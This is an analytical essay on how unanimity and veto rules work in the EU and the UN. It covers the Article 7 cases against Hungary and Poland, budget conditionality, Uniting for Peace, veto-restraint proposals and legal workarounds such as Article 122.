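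Greece had a more ordinary reason for delaying the 21st package of sanctions that summer. The package would have banned shipping Russian liquefied gas to other parts of the world, and Greek companies own one of the largest merchant fleets. Greece dropped its veto when the others exempted some shipments under prewar contracts. This was not linkage, because Greece would have borne much of the cost of the ban. France's demand looks much more like Orbán's, even though France is one of the states that unanimity is supposed to protect the others from.

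### Is majority voting faster, and are the decisions better?

*Institutional Reform and Decision-Making Efficiency in the European Union* (Schulz and König, 2000), a statistical study of Commission proposals from 1984 to 1995, found that majority voting in the Council shortened the time to a decision, while a larger role for the European Parliament lengthened it. Unanimity may have been slower partly because governments kept it for subjects on which they expected to disagree.

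EU governments can also reach unanimity quickly. They adopted three packages of sanctions within days of Russia's invasion in 2022 and had adopted twenty by the summer of 2026. In June 2025, the Commission proposed another package, which needed unanimity, and a plan to end imports of Russian gas. It based the gas plan on the EU's trade and energy powers so that the plan needed only a qualified majority and Hungary could not veto it, as Verfassungsblog's *A Legal Scalpel Instead of an Axe* explains.

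Slovakia's veto delayed the sanctions by several weeks, but the EU still adopted them in July 2025. Majority voting allowed the EU to pass the gas law over Hungarian and Slovak opposition, but the law took until January 2026 because the European Parliament also had to approve it.

There is less evidence on how the veto affects the content of EU texts. Human Rights Watch reports that the EU's diplomatic service, fearing vetoes, proposes unambitious texts, and that governments then weaken them further to get unanimous agreement. This is plausible, but Human Rights Watch campaigns against the veto, and nobody can observe the texts that diplomats would have written under another rule. Human Rights Watch also lists sanctions that all the governments accepted, including those on Belarus, Myanmar, Syria and Venezuela.

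Drafters also have to compromise under qualified majority voting (QMV). The Council normally holds a formal vote only once it expects a proposal to pass, so its voting records leave out proposals that a blocking minority stopped. Ministers also prefer to win over reluctant governments even when they could outvote them, though EUmatrix's *EU Council* (2026) finds that open dissent has grown. But under QMV, a proposal's supporters can stop making concessions once they have enough votes, whereas under unanimity they have to satisfy every government.

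## How did Hungary and Poland shield each other from Article 7?

Hungary and Poland also used the threat of a veto to protect each other from punishment. Under Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union, the other governments can suspend a state's rights, including its right to vote in the Council, if it breaches the EU values listed in Article 2, such as democracy, the rule of law and respect for human rights. Both countries faced the procedure at the same time from September 2018 to May 2024, and neither lost any rights. In a post for the Prague research institute Europeum, Jankovsky notes that Article 7 has been nicknamed "the dead provision".

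### The three stages

The *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* provides for a finding of risk, a finding of breach and a suspension of rights. The accused state has no vote at any stage. With 27 members and one of them accused, the thresholds are these:

| Stage | Who can propose it | Votes needed | Can one friendly state block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear risk of a serious breach | Nine governments, the Parliament or the Commission | 21 of the other 26 | No, it takes six |
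| Serious and persistent breach | Nine governments or the Commission | All of the other 26, not counting abstentions | Yes |
| Suspension of rights | Possible only after a finding of breach | 19 of the other 26, with 65% of their population | No |

A finding of risk is a warning, to which the Council can attach recommendations. A finding of breach carries no penalty by itself, but the Council can suspend a state's rights only after such a finding. National leaders must agree unanimously that the state has breached the EU's values, and ministers then decide the penalty by qualified majority. ECNL (2025), a European centre for non-profit law, gives that majority as 72% of the other states. News reports often simplify this procedure by saying that suspension requires unanimity.

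Under the treaty, the leaders can find a breach without first finding a risk of one. The Parliament must consent to either finding but can propose only the finding of risk.

Under Article 354 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020), an abstention does not prevent a finding of breach, so a leader who wants to protect another member state has to vote openly against the finding. But abstaining has the same effect as voting no on a finding of risk, which needs the votes of four fifths of all the other members.

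### Why one friend is enough

Article 354 takes the vote away only from "the Member State in question", so Hungary still votes when Poland is accused, and vice versa. A government that expects to be accused therefore needs just one reliable ally among the other 26, and a second accused state has the strongest reason to be that ally.

Governments wrote the sanctions into the Treaty of Amsterdam in 1997, when the EU had 15 members, and they seem to have planned for only one offender at a time. They added the finding of risk a few years later as a milder and more orderly first step, after the other members had tried in 2000 to isolate Austria diplomatically because a far-right party had joined its government.

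Hungary promised to protect Poland before either country faced an Article 7 case. In January 2016, as the Commission was preparing to examine new Polish laws on the constitutional court, Viktor Orbán said on Hungarian radio that sanctions on Poland would need unanimity and that Hungary would never support them. The Commission proposed a finding of risk against Poland on 20 December 2017, citing more than a dozen laws that had weakened the independence of the courts, and Hungary repeated its promise. After the Parliament proposed a finding of risk against Hungary on 12 September 2018, the Polish foreign ministry announced that Poland would vote against any sanctions.

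The European Parliament's vote to start the Article 7 procedure needed two thirds of the votes cast. There were 448 members in favour, 197 against and 48 abstaining, so the share in favour was 69% without the abstentions and 65% with them. Hungary argued in court that abstentions counted as votes cast and the motion had therefore failed. The EU's Court of Justice rejected the argument in June 2021.

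Neither Hungary nor Poland ever had to cast the vote it had promised, because nobody with the power to propose a finding of breach did so. Their agreement acted as a pocket veto by making such a proposal look pointless.

### Eight years of hearings

Ministers first questioned Poland in June 2018 and Hungary in September 2019, a year after the Parliament's vote. Neither country had a hearing between December 2019 and June 2021, partly because of the pandemic. By May 2025 the Council had held eight hearings on Hungary. In neither case did the Council vote on whether there was a clear risk of a breach.

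The promised vetoes cannot fully explain this. A finding of risk needs the support of 21 of the other 26 governments, so Hungary or Poland would have needed five more governments to block a finding against the other. Ministers may have thought a warning useless if the pact ruled out any penalty. But a warning would still have recorded that at least four fifths of the other governments saw a serious danger, and set out what the accused state should change.

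The other governments had their own reasons for avoiding a vote. They needed Hungary's consent on foreign policy, tax and the budget, and few of them wanted a precedent for judging one another's courts and media. Party loyalty also mattered, because until March 2021 Orbán's party, Fidesz, belonged to the European People's Party (EPP), the centre-right alliance that included the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, and several other leaders. Some ministers may also have worried about losing, since Hungary could have presented the result as an acquittal if only 18 or 19 governments had supported a finding of risk.

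Many members of the Parliament blamed the other institutions more than the treaty. In November 2025 the Parliament adopted a resolution on Hungary by 415 votes to 193, with 28 abstentions, according to its *Existence of a clear risk of a serious breach by Hungary*. Sophie Wilmès, who followed the case for the liberal group, said members had lost count of the hearings. They now wanted a finding of breach, which the Parliament has no power to propose. Tineke Strik, the Dutch Green who led the work on the resolution, told Eunews (2025) that a "lack of decisive action by the Commission and the Council" had allowed democracy in Hungary to erode.

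Strik's criticism is fair about the finding of risk, which no single government could have blocked. The pact alone was enough to prevent a finding of breach, because Hungary could veto it even if the 25 remaining governments were all determined to punish Poland. Governments that did not want to judge a neighbour could also point to another government's promised veto as a reason not to act.

### Could the others have ignored the second vote?

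In 2016 the American legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele proposed a way round the pact. If the EU accused both states at the same time, it could exclude both from voting on either case, leaving 25 governments to decide.

Her argument depends on why the treaty excludes the accused state. The usual reason is that nobody should judge their own case, which is also why a party to a dispute must abstain in the UN Security Council. A government facing the same charge has nearly as much interest in an acquittal as the accused. EU judges also tend to read the treaties so that each article has some effect, and Article 7 has none if two offenders can protect each other.

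The wording of Article 354 counts against excluding both accused states from the vote, because it refers to one member state. A more serious objection is that if an accusation were enough to remove a vote, the Commission or any nine governments could silence an expected dissenter by accusing it. The EU could avoid this by excluding only a state against which the Council had already made a finding of risk, since at least 21 governments would then have agreed that the danger was real. However, the Council never made such a finding against Hungary or Poland.

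Another possible argument rests on the duty of sincere cooperation, which requires member states to help the EU carry out its tasks. In *Hungary*, a review of the year's legal developments, Wahl (2026) reports a January 2026 judgment by the Court of Justice. The Court held that Hungary had compromised sincere cooperation by voting at the UN's drugs commission against the position on cannabis that EU governments had agreed. So a government can break EU law by how it votes. But that case involved an agreed position on a subject where only the EU can act, and an Article 7 vote on another member's guilt has neither feature.

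The Court of Justice could have settled the question quickly, because a state found in breach may ask it to review the procedure and it must then rule within a month. But neither the Commission nor a group of nine governments ever proposed a finding of breach, so the question never reached the Court. By the end of 2023 the argument had become less useful, since Hungary's next likely protector was Slovakia, which nobody had accused.

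### Withholding money by majority vote

The EU had more success withholding money, which did not require unanimity. In May 2018 the Commission proposed a law to protect the EU's budget from states whose courts or public authorities could not be trusted to deal with fraud and corruption. This became the conditionality regulation of December 2020. Under it, the Commission proposes a measure, such as suspending payments, and the Council decides by qualified majority voting (QMV).

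The accused state keeps its vote under this regulation, but a single vote has little effect. Hungary and Poland together have about a tenth of the EU's population, far too little for a blocking minority.

The Commission had wanted an even stronger rule. Under its 2018 draft, a measure would have taken effect unless a qualified majority voted it down, so a government trying to protect another would have had to persuade most of the others. The final text reversed this, and a measure takes effect only if a qualified majority approves it.

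The regulation also covers much less than Article 7, because the breach must affect the EU's financial interests, or seriously risk doing so, "in a sufficiently direct way". That easily includes a case where judges cannot prosecute theft from EU funds, but not a ban on a gay pride march.

### The budget veto of 2020

Hungary and Poland did not have the votes to stop the regulation, so they blocked spending that required unanimity. In November 2020 governments were about to approve a seven-year budget of about €1.1 trillion and a €750 billion pandemic recovery fund. On 16 November a qualified majority of ambassadors supported the regulation, and at the same meeting Hungary and Poland refused to consent to the budget and the fund.

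Ten days later Orbán and the Polish prime minister, Mateusz Morawiecki, met in Budapest and declared that neither would accept a proposal the other found unacceptable. The pact now covered the budget as well as Article 7. It was also stronger, because the other governments could no longer win over either country with a separate offer.

However, Hungary and Poland would both have lost out without an agreement. The old spending ceilings would have carried over, but the recovery fund could not have started, and both countries expected to be among its largest beneficiaries relative to the size of their economies. The Commission also signalled that the other 25 member states could set up a recovery fund of their own.

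The leaders reached a compromise on 10 December that left the text of the regulation unchanged. They declared that the Commission would write guidelines before using the regulation, and that if a state challenged it in court, the Commission would delay the guidelines until the judgment. Hungary and Poland then dropped their veto, and in March 2021 both challenged the regulation in court.

Hungary and Poland argued, among other things, that the regulation illegally bypassed Article 7. On 16 February 2022 the Court of Justice dismissed both cases. It held that Article 7 punishes serious breaches of any of the EU's values, while the regulation protects the budget and applies only where a breach threatens it directly.

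The veto therefore gained the two governments about fourteen months. The delay was useful to Orbán, who faced an election on 3 April 2022 and won it. The Commission opened the case against Hungary later that month. Critics objected that the leaders had no right to tell the Commission when to apply a law, since the treaties give the European Council no legislative role. But the alternative was a long dispute over the recovery fund during a pandemic, and the text of the regulation did not change.

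### What the EU withheld

In September 2022 the Commission proposed suspending €7.5 billion of Hungary's regional funding under the regulation. By early December Hungary was blocking an €18 billion loan to Ukraine and a minimum tax on large companies. Later that month the governments reduced the suspension to €6.3 billion and Hungary lifted both vetoes. Hungary had also begun some anti-corruption reforms, so nobody can say exactly how much the vetoes contributed to the reduction.

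The Commission withheld far more money under two other sets of rules. One requires states to respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights when they spend regional funds. The other ties each payment from the recovery fund to agreed reforms, so the Commission could demand changes to the courts in both Hungary and Poland. It never used the conditionality regulation against Poland.

| Date | Country | What happened | Amount |
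|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Hungary | Council suspended regional funds under the regulation | €6.3 billion |
| December 2022 | Hungary | Commission withheld other regional and recovery funds | About €21 billion |
| December 2023 | Hungary | Commission released funds after a court reform | €10.2 billion |
| February 2024 | Poland | Commission cleared the way for frozen funds | Up to €137 billion |
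| December 2024 | Hungary | Suspended funds expired for good | About €1 billion |
| May 2026 | Hungary | Commission offered to release funds in return for reforms | €16.4 billion |

The Hungarian rows do not add up to a running balance, because Hungary's share of the recovery fund later grew and the Commission made some smaller payments.

Withholding the money produced concessions that the hearings had not. In 2022 Poland abolished a disciplinary chamber that had punished judges for their rulings, though the Commission considered its replacement inadequate. Hungary strengthened its national council of judges in 2023. Both governments did roughly what they thought would unlock the money and stopped there. The Commission also had political reasons to be generous. It released the €10.2 billion the day before it needed Orbán's cooperation on Ukraine, and the Parliament challenged that decision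 in court.

The Commission could also sue a member state before the Court of Justice, and no government could veto the suit. In October 2021 the court ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day over the disciplinary chamber, and the Commission deducted the fines from Poland's EU funds. On 21 April 2026 the court ruled that a 2021 Hungarian law restricting what minors could see about homosexuality and transgender people breached Article 2 itself. Wahl notes that the court had never before found a breach of the EU's founding values.

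Under Article 7, all 26 leaders would have had to agree on a similar finding. The judges limited their new power to "manifest and particularly serious breaches". They cannot take away a state's vote, but they can order fines if it ignores the ruling.

### Poland votes, and Slovakia steps in

Poland's governing party, Law and Justice, lost its majority in the October 2023 election, and Donald Tusk became prime minister in December. The Commission unblocked the €137 billion two months later. On 29 May 2024 it withdrew its Article 7 proposal, which it could do alone because it had made the proposal.

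The new government had changed few laws by then. President Andrzej Duda, an ally of Law and Justice, could veto its bills, so the Commission relied mostly on a plan for reforms and the government's promise to obey the courts. John Morijn and Kim Lane Scheppele, whose argument Wahl summarises, believe the Commission released Poland's money too quickly. They think it should pay only once the new laws are in force and officials apply them.

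Hungary had lost Poland's protection. Poland chaired the Council's meetings in the first half of 2025, and its minister assured the European Parliament (2025) that the Council would twice discuss the rule of law in Hungary. But Orbán already had a possible new protector in Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico. Beside Orbán in Budapest in January 2024, Fico said that he would never agree to punish a country for defending its sovereignty.

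Because Slovakia replaced Poland as Hungary's protector, it is harder to tell what held the Council back. If Poland's veto had been the only obstacle, the other governments would probably have acted in 2024. They did not, but they had every reason to expect a Slovak veto in its place. The evidence is clearer for the finding of risk. Neither Poland nor Slovakia could have blocked it alone, but the Council still held no vote on it in the two years before Orbán lost power.

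### What the Hungarian election changed

In late 2025 Csaba Dömötör, a Fidesz member of the European Parliament, said that the procedures against Hungary were meant only to pressure the country and that it would give its answer in the election, according to bne IntelliNews' *EU commissioner says EC still shares concerns that triggered Article 7 procedure*. On 12 April 2026 Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 141 of the 199 seats in Hungary's parliament, enough to amend the constitution.

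Magyar took office in May, after voters removed Orbán's government. By mid-July Hungary had amended its constitution to restore the full powers of the constitutional court and joined the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates fraud against the EU budget and which Orbán had always refused to join. Euronews' *Rule of law in Hungary shows radical change under Magyar, EU says* (2026) adds that Magyar dismantled the Sovereignty Protection Office, which Orbán had set up to investigate alleged foreign agents. Eight years of Article 7 proceedings, which could only try to persuade or punish Orbán's government, had achieved nothing comparable.

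Freezing the funds may have contributed to that result. Magyar campaigned on recovering the money, as Tusk had in Poland. But withholding it also gave Orbán someone to blame. bne IntelliNews' *LIBE’s fact-finding delegation in rule of law visit met with hostility* describes how the scrutiny let his government use the Commission as a scapegoat, and how Fidesz accused Tisza of blocking the funds, though the EU had suspended them before Tisza existed. Two elections, in which voters also cared about prices, corruption and public services, are not enough to measure the effect of the freeze.

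Elections cannot remove every government that Article 7 is meant to restrain. Orbán and Law and Justice had both tilted the competition in their favour, but they still counted the votes honestly enough to lose. The case for Article 7 would be strongest against a government that had made itself impossible to vote out, but a single friendly state could still protect that government with its veto.

### The dispute over closing the case

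Hungary's case was still open in December 2026. The Council discussed it in May and June but did not decide to close it. Because the Parliament started the case, it would have to withdraw its own proposal. *MEPs on track to end article 7 'nuclear option' against Hungary* (Genovese, 2026) puts the majority needed at 480 of 719 members, assuming everybody votes. Article 354 requires two thirds of the votes cast, which must also be a majority of all members, so abstentions would lower the number needed, as they did when the Parliament opened the case in 2018.

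The EPP wants to close the Article 7 procedure against Hungary now. Tisza belongs to the EPP, as Fidesz once did, and the EPP Group's *End Article 7 proceedings against Hungary* states that the country no longer breaches the EU's core values. The EPP's 184 members and almost 200 from three groups further to the right would give a motion to do so about 380 votes. It would fail only if more than about 190 members voted against it. The Greens and The Left could not reach that number without the Socialists or the liberals, so those two groups could let the motion pass by abstaining.

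Those who want to wait point to what Hungary has not yet done. As of September, the government had not repealed the 2021 law on minors or said that it would, although the Court of Justice had ruled against the law in April. Strik told Genovese that repealing it was on the Parliament's checklist. The Commission's July report also criticised how rarely Hungary prosecutes and convicts people in high-level corruption cases.

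*Assessment regarding the Article 7 procedure and EU fundamental values* (2026), by the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and six other organisations, welcomes the new government's reforms but calls them "far from comprehensive". It also points out that the procedure covers human rights questions that no other EU procedure addresses. This is a good reason not to close the case early, particularly once the Commission has paid out the money and lost that source of pressure. But Article 7 is meant for a clear risk of a serious breach, and a government that is repairing its institutions, even slowly, may no longer pose one.

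A delegation from the Parliament that visited Hungary in late October saw many positive changes but still had concerns and expected further progress (Karóczkai, 2026, *Az EP-delegáció szerint sok pozitív változás történt Magyarországon, de maradtak még aggályaik*). Strik expected to finish her report in early 2027. On 7 December, Euronews' *Socialists put brakes on Hungary's bid to end EU rule-of-law scrutiny* (2026) reported that the Socialists were demanding more democratic reforms from Magyar, and that the question had become linked to negotiations over the Parliament's mid-term reshuffle, in which the political groups share out its senior posts.

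## How do institutions act despite a veto, and can a veto be abolished?

The EU needed unanimity to suspend Hungary's vote, so it withheld funds from Hungary under a regulation that needed only a qualified majority. Governments blocked by a veto usually look for a way around it, such as another body, another legal basis or a smaller group that can act alone. UN members have used such alternatives since 1950.

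### Uniting for Peace

When Soviet delegates returned to the Security Council in August 1950 and began vetoing again, the Council could no longer direct the war in Korea. The United States turned to the General Assembly, where each member has one vote and none has a veto. On 3 November the Assembly adopted the Uniting for Peace resolution by 52 votes to 5. Under the resolution, if disagreement among the permanent members stops the Council from keeping the peace, the Assembly is to take up the matter immediately. It can recommend collective measures, including armed force after a breach of the peace or an act of aggression.

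Either body can start the procedure. Any nine members of the Council can refer a matter to the Assembly, because a referral is procedural and the veto does not apply. A majority of the Assembly can also call an emergency special session, though its recommendations then need two thirds of the members present and voting. Security Council Report counts eight referrals by the Council and five cases in which the Assembly acted on its own. After 1982 the Council made no referral until 27 February 2022, when it sent the invasion of Ukraine to the Assembly by 11 votes to 1, with Russia against. Three days later the Assembly deplored the invasion by 141 votes to 5, much as the vetoed Council draft would have.

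But the Assembly can only recommend action, so the outcome depends heavily on powerful states, as two crises in the autumn of 1956 show. Britain and France vetoed draft resolutions on Israel's attack on Egypt, which they were about to join, and the Soviet Union vetoed one on its own invasion of Hungary. The Council referred both crises to the Assembly, which called for foreign troops to withdraw from both countries. British and French troops left Egypt within two months, largely because the United States had refused to support the pound. The Assembly also sent a peacekeeping force to Egypt, with the Egyptian government's consent. Soviet troops stayed in Hungary, and no state was willing to put comparable pressure on the Soviet Union.

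The Assembly has used the procedure to recommend military help only once, for Korea in February 1951. Lawyers still disagree about whether the Assembly authorised anything new or only endorsed what the Council had decided before the Soviets returned. Some argue that the Assembly can ask states to help a victim of aggression but cannot approve force that the UN Charter otherwise forbids. On this view, its recommendation adds political support but no legal authority, because states may defend a victim of attack anyway.

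Recommendations work better when willing states can carry them out by themselves. In November 2022 the Assembly recommended a register of the damage Russia had caused in Ukraine, and six months later the Council of Europe, a separate organisation of European states, set one up in The Hague. The Assembly could do much less about the American veto on Palestine's membership. In May 2024 it gave Palestine extra rights in Assembly meetings, but it could not admit Palestine as a member without the Security Council's approval.

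The legal scholar Larry Johnson, whom Security Council Report cites, thinks the Uniting for Peace procedure is now largely unnecessary. In 1950 the Assembly met for only part of the year, and the Charter barred it from making recommendations on a dispute the Council was dealing with. It now meets all year and in practice takes up the same crises as the Council. In December 2016, for instance, it created a body to collect evidence of crimes in Syria without using the procedure.

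### A debate after every veto

In April 2022 the Assembly adopted a milder rule proposed by Liechtenstein. Whenever a permanent member casts a veto, the Assembly must debate the subject within ten working days, unless an emergency special session is already dealing with it. The vetoing state may speak first. It does not have to explain itself, but every vetoing state has chosen to speak.

The resolution had 83 sponsors, among them Britain, France and the United States. These three gave up very little by supporting it. Britain and France no longer cast vetoes, and the Assembly was already discussing Israel and the Palestinians, the subject of most American vetoes, in a special session. The rule also embarrassed Russia two months after its invasion of Ukraine.

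The Assembly had held thirteen of these debates by the end of 2025. Global Issues describes one on 1 October 2026, after China and Russia closed the panel monitoring sanctions on Iran. China's delegate blamed the United States for leaving the nuclear deal and bombing Iran during negotiations, and the EU's delegate argued that the panel was still needed. The Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, then had to send the Council a summary. He admitted that such debates "cannot substitute for effective Security Council action".

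There is little sign that the prospect of a debate deters vetoes. China and Russia vetoed new sanctions on North Korea a month after the Assembly adopted the rule, and vetoes blocked more drafts in 2024 than in any year since 1986. Some scholars want a standing group to prepare an Assembly resolution after each veto, so that the debate leads to a decision. A UN official told Security Council Report that this might only add bureaucracy, since interested governments already draft such resolutions when they think they can pass them.

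### Promises of restraint

Other reformers have asked the permanent members to promise not to use the veto against efforts to stop atrocities. In 2015 France and Mexico proposed that the five make this promise in a voluntary agreement. The same year a group of small and medium-sized states called ACT (Accountability, Coherence and Transparency) launched a code of conduct for all UN members. Its signatories promise not to vote against a credible draft resolution that aims to prevent or end genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes.

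By March 2026, 107 states supported the French-Mexican proposal and 130 had signed the ACT code. France and Britain, which have not used the veto since 1989, are the only permanent members that have signed the code, and France is the only one of the five that supports the proposal. China, Russia and the United States, which have cast every veto since then, have neither supported the proposal nor signed the code.

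The ACT code leaves its signatories room for judgment. Britain insisted that it cover only "credible" drafts, possibly to exclude those that used atrocities as a pretext. The code also allows abstentions, and enough of them can keep a draft below the nine votes it needs. France has suggested that the Secretary-General could identify mass atrocities at the request of the UN's human rights chief or of fifty states, but the permanent members have not agreed to this either.

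Some lawyers argue that no promise is needed. Jennifer Trahan contends that a veto that blocks action against atrocities already violates international law, including the Genocide Convention. In September 2025, Slovenia's president asked the Assembly to seek the International Court of Justice's opinion on the question. Sceptics reply that governments worded their 2005 declaration on the responsibility to protect populations to avoid creating a legal duty for the Council to act. Even if the court agreed with Trahan, its opinion would not be binding. It would help most if other Council members were willing to treat an unlawful veto as void, which they have never done.

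### Kosovo and the power to act alone

In March 1999 NATO began bombing Yugoslavia to stop its forces from attacking Albanians in Kosovo. The UN Charter allows force only in self-defence or with the Council's authority, but NATO did not ask for authorisation because it expected a veto. Two days into the campaign, Russia proposed that the Council demand an end to the bombing, and lost by 12 votes to 3. The vote did not authorise the bombing, though NATO's supporters took it as a kind of approval. An independent commission co-chaired by Richard Goldstone later concluded that the intervention was illegal but legitimate.

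The political scientist Erik Voeten used such cases to explain how a veto can lose much of its value without any change in the rules. In *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action* (2001), he argued that a veto holder's bargaining power depends on what the others can do without it. The veto preserves the status quo if they can do nothing, but if they can act anyway, it only determines whether they act through the Council or outside it.

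Suppose the Council is deciding how forcefully to intervene, on a scale from 0 to 10, and Russia's ideal is 2 while the United States wants 10. If a veto means that nothing happens, which is 0 on the scale, Russia will accept anything up to 4, because 4 is as far from its ideal as 0 is.

Now suppose the United States and its allies could intervene by themselves at a level of 8. Russia would then get 8 if it used its veto, so it does better by accepting anything lower. But the United States would spend money and lose legitimacy by acting alone. If avoiding this is worth 2 points to it, it will accept anything above 6. The two can therefore agree on a level between 6 and 8. Russia would have vetoed any of these levels if the United States had no alternative. If avoiding the expense and lost legitimacy were worth more than 8 points, the United States would rather do nothing than act alone, and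 Russia could again refuse anything above 4.

The end of the Kosovo war fits the argument well. NATO could bomb without the Council's approval, but it wanted the UN to run Kosovo afterwards, and for that it needed Russia's consent. In June 1999 the Council approved a UN administration and a NATO-led force by 14 votes to none, with China abstaining. In return, the resolution reaffirmed Yugoslavia's sovereignty over Kosovo, as Russia had insisted.

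Few states have an outside option like NATO's. A group of small countries cannot threaten to intervene without the Council, so the option mainly shifts power from a permanent member that uses its veto to one with a stronger army. It also doesn't help with decisions that need the Council's approval to have legal effect, such as admitting a state to the UN.

### Constructive abstention and enhanced cooperation

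EU governments can also work around a veto. When Hungary and Poland blocked the recovery fund in 2020, the other 25 governments could have set up their own fund, and in early 2024 officials had prepared ways to fund Ukraine without Hungary. The EU treaties also contain procedures for acting without a reluctant member, which differ mainly in how many governments must agree to use them.

| Procedure | Consent needed to use it | Who must apply the result |
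|---|---|---|
| Constructive abstention | Nobody votes against | Every state except those that abstained |
| Enhanced cooperation | Normally a qualified majority; all 27 in foreign policy | At least nine participating states |
| Article 122 | A qualified majority | All member states |
| Passerelle clause | All 27 governments | All member states |

Under constructive abstention, a government lets a foreign policy decision pass and formally declares that it will not apply it. The government accepts that the decision commits the EU and must not obstruct it. The decision fails if the states abstaining in this way make up at least a third of the members and a third of the population. Kiorri cites Cyprus, which abstained in 2008 when the EU sent a police and justice mission to Kosovo, and Austria, Ireland and Malta, which abstained in 2022 on paying for weapons for Ukraine. The procedure suits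 neutral countries with a real objection to taking part. It does not help against a government that wants to stop the others, or wants something in return for letting them go ahead.

Enhanced cooperation lets nine or more EU states adopt common rules that apply only to them. Spain and Italy challenged its use for a common European patent, which they had opposed because it favoured English, French and German. They argued that the other 25 states were evading a unanimity requirement. In 2013 the Court of Justice dismissed the case and held that governments may use the procedure on subjects that require unanimity.

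When a smaller group of EU members uses the enhanced cooperation procedure, the participants still vote by whatever rule the treaty sets for the subject. Eleven governments got permission for a joint tax on financial transactions in 2013, but they needed unanimity among themselves and never agreed on one. In foreign policy, Johannes Schäffer points out in Verfassungsblog, all 27 members must consent before a smaller group can start. This makes the procedure close to useless there. The procedure also failed to protect the €90 billion loan to Ukraine, because the loan relied on a change to the EU's long-term budget that Hungary could veto.

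### Article 122 and the Russian assets

Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the Council take measures "appropriate to the economic situation" by qualified majority, without a vote in the Parliament. The Council used this article in December 2025 to keep about €210 billion of the Russian central bank's money frozen, over the opposition of Hungary and Slovakia. Until then the freeze had been a foreign policy sanction that any member government could end by vetoing its renewal.

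Critics say the Council used an economic power to make a foreign policy decision, for which the treaties require unanimity. Kiorri also reports the objection that the article does not define how serious an emergency must be. The article's defenders reply that its wording is broad and mentions energy shortages only as an example. They add that returning the money would help Russia continue a war that has already done severe economic damage to the EU.

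The reply is convincing about the damage but less so about the emergency. The money had been frozen for almost four years, and the danger in December 2025 was that a government might veto the next renewal. If the prospect of a veto counts as an emergency, a majority could use Article 122 whenever a veto would do enough damage. The EU had already used it in 2022 for a levy on energy companies' extra profits. ExxonMobil challenged the levy in court, partly on the grounds that EU taxes need unanimity. When Kiorri wrote in the spring of 2026, no court had annulled a measure for relying on Article 122, but the number of cases was growing.

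Some lawyers would go further and reinterpret the unanimity rule itself. According to Schäffer, Armin von Bogdandy and Luke Spieker argued in 2025 that a Hungarian veto of sanctions on Russia would breach the EU's basic values so gravely that it would be void, and that a majority could then decide. Martijn van den Brink and Mark Dawson called this an illegal and even illiberal attempt to override a specific rule with vague principles. Their argument is stronger, because the treaty already has a procedure, Article 7, for suspending the vote of a state that breaches those values. Lucia Rossi proposed using it to suspend Hungary's vote on sanctions alone, but Slovakia could have blocked the necessary finding of breach.

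Under Schäffer's own, more modest proposal, ministers would agree unanimously on the aim of the sanctions and the criteria for listing people, then choose the names and products by qualified majority. The EU worked roughly like this in 1998, when it followed brief unanimous positions on Yugoslavia with detailed regulations. A government could still veto the first decision or demand exceptions in it, but it would have one chance to do so instead of a new one with every list.

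### What it costs to go round a veto

The most obvious drawback of acting despite a veto is the loss of legal force. Every UN member must obey the Security Council's sanctions, but a state can ignore a General Assembly recommendation, as the Soviet Union did in 1956. The same is true in the EU when 26 leaders issue a statement that the whole European Council would normally adopt. Thu Nguyen told Kiorri that publishing one set of conclusions for 27 states and another on Ukraine for 26 makes the EU look unable to act as one. She is right about the impression, but a single vague text would only have hidden the disagreement that caused the split.

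A powerful state that others have bypassed can also refuse to pay. The Soviet Union would not contribute to the peacekeeping force in Egypt, and both it and France refused to pay for a later one in the Congo, because they thought the Assembly had exceeded its powers. In 1962 the International Court of Justice advised that every member had to share the cost. By 1964 the Soviet Union owed so much that it should have lost its vote in the Assembly, but members held almost no votes that session so they would not have to enforce the rule. The following year the United States stopped insisting on it.

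Bypassing a veto sets a precedent that other states can use, including the one whose veto was bypassed. When Vladimir Putin announced the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, he cited NATO's bombing of Belgrade without the Security Council's approval. Russia would very probably have invaded anyway, but NATO's intervention in Kosovo made it harder for Western governments to argue that only the Security Council may authorise such a war. A future majority could likewise use Article 122 for purposes that today's majority would hate.

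A bypassed state also loses the protection of its veto, whether or not it was abusing it. Ireland and Malta rely on the veto to keep control of their taxes, so the 2022 levy should worry them even if they supported it. Belgium, which holds most of the frozen Russian money, feared lawsuits and retaliation if the EU lent the money to Ukraine. In December 2025 the other leaders chose to borrow instead, but Belgium had to rely on their political restraint, a weaker safeguard than a veto, at a time when a majority was looking for ways to avoid vetoes.

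These drawbacks need to be weighed against those of giving in. Patrick Müller warned in Kiorri's article that concessions to a government that is taking others hostage encourage it to try again. A workaround avoids rewarding it. This is a good argument against making concessions to win Orbán's vote, but it does not apply to a state like Belgium, which had a real interest in the decision it opposed.

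### Why vetoes are so hard to remove

Under Article 108 of the UN Charter, an amendment needs the votes of two thirds of the General Assembly. Two thirds of UN members (129 of 193) must then ratify it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. A single permanent member can therefore prevent the veto from being abolished, even if the other 192 states ratify the amendment.

The permanent members have given way on other matters. In December 1963 the Assembly voted to add four elected seats to the Security Council. Among the permanent members, France and the Soviet Union voted against, Britain and the United States abstained, and only the Nationalist government, which held China's seat, voted in favour. By 1965 all five had ratified the change, mainly because none wanted to antagonise the many new states of Africa and Asia. But the enlargement left their veto intact. Scharpf's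 observation that governments will trade almost anything except their veto applies especially to the permanent members. Giving up the veto would expose them to decisions on subjects nobody can foresee, so it is hard to say what other states could offer in return.

EU governments can use a passerelle clause to change some voting rules without a new treaty. One clause covers most subjects except defence, and another covers foreign policy without military implications. Both require every government's consent, so any government can block the change. Under the first clause, any national parliament can also block it within six months. Kiorri reports that governments have never used either clause since the Lisbon Treaty introduced them in 2009.

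### When governments did give it up

Unanimity rules have been abandoned before. The League of Nations could not easily drop its rule, because every member of its Council had to ratify any amendment to the Covenant. The founders of the UN avoided this by setting up a new organisation. A state that disliked the new voting rule could stay out, but it could not keep the old rule for everyone else, and few wanted to be outside an organisation that the war's victors were founding. The League's remaining members dissolved it in April 1946. The great powers kept their own veto, so they lost nothing by the change. Even so, it was possible only because a world war had so thoroughly discredited the League.

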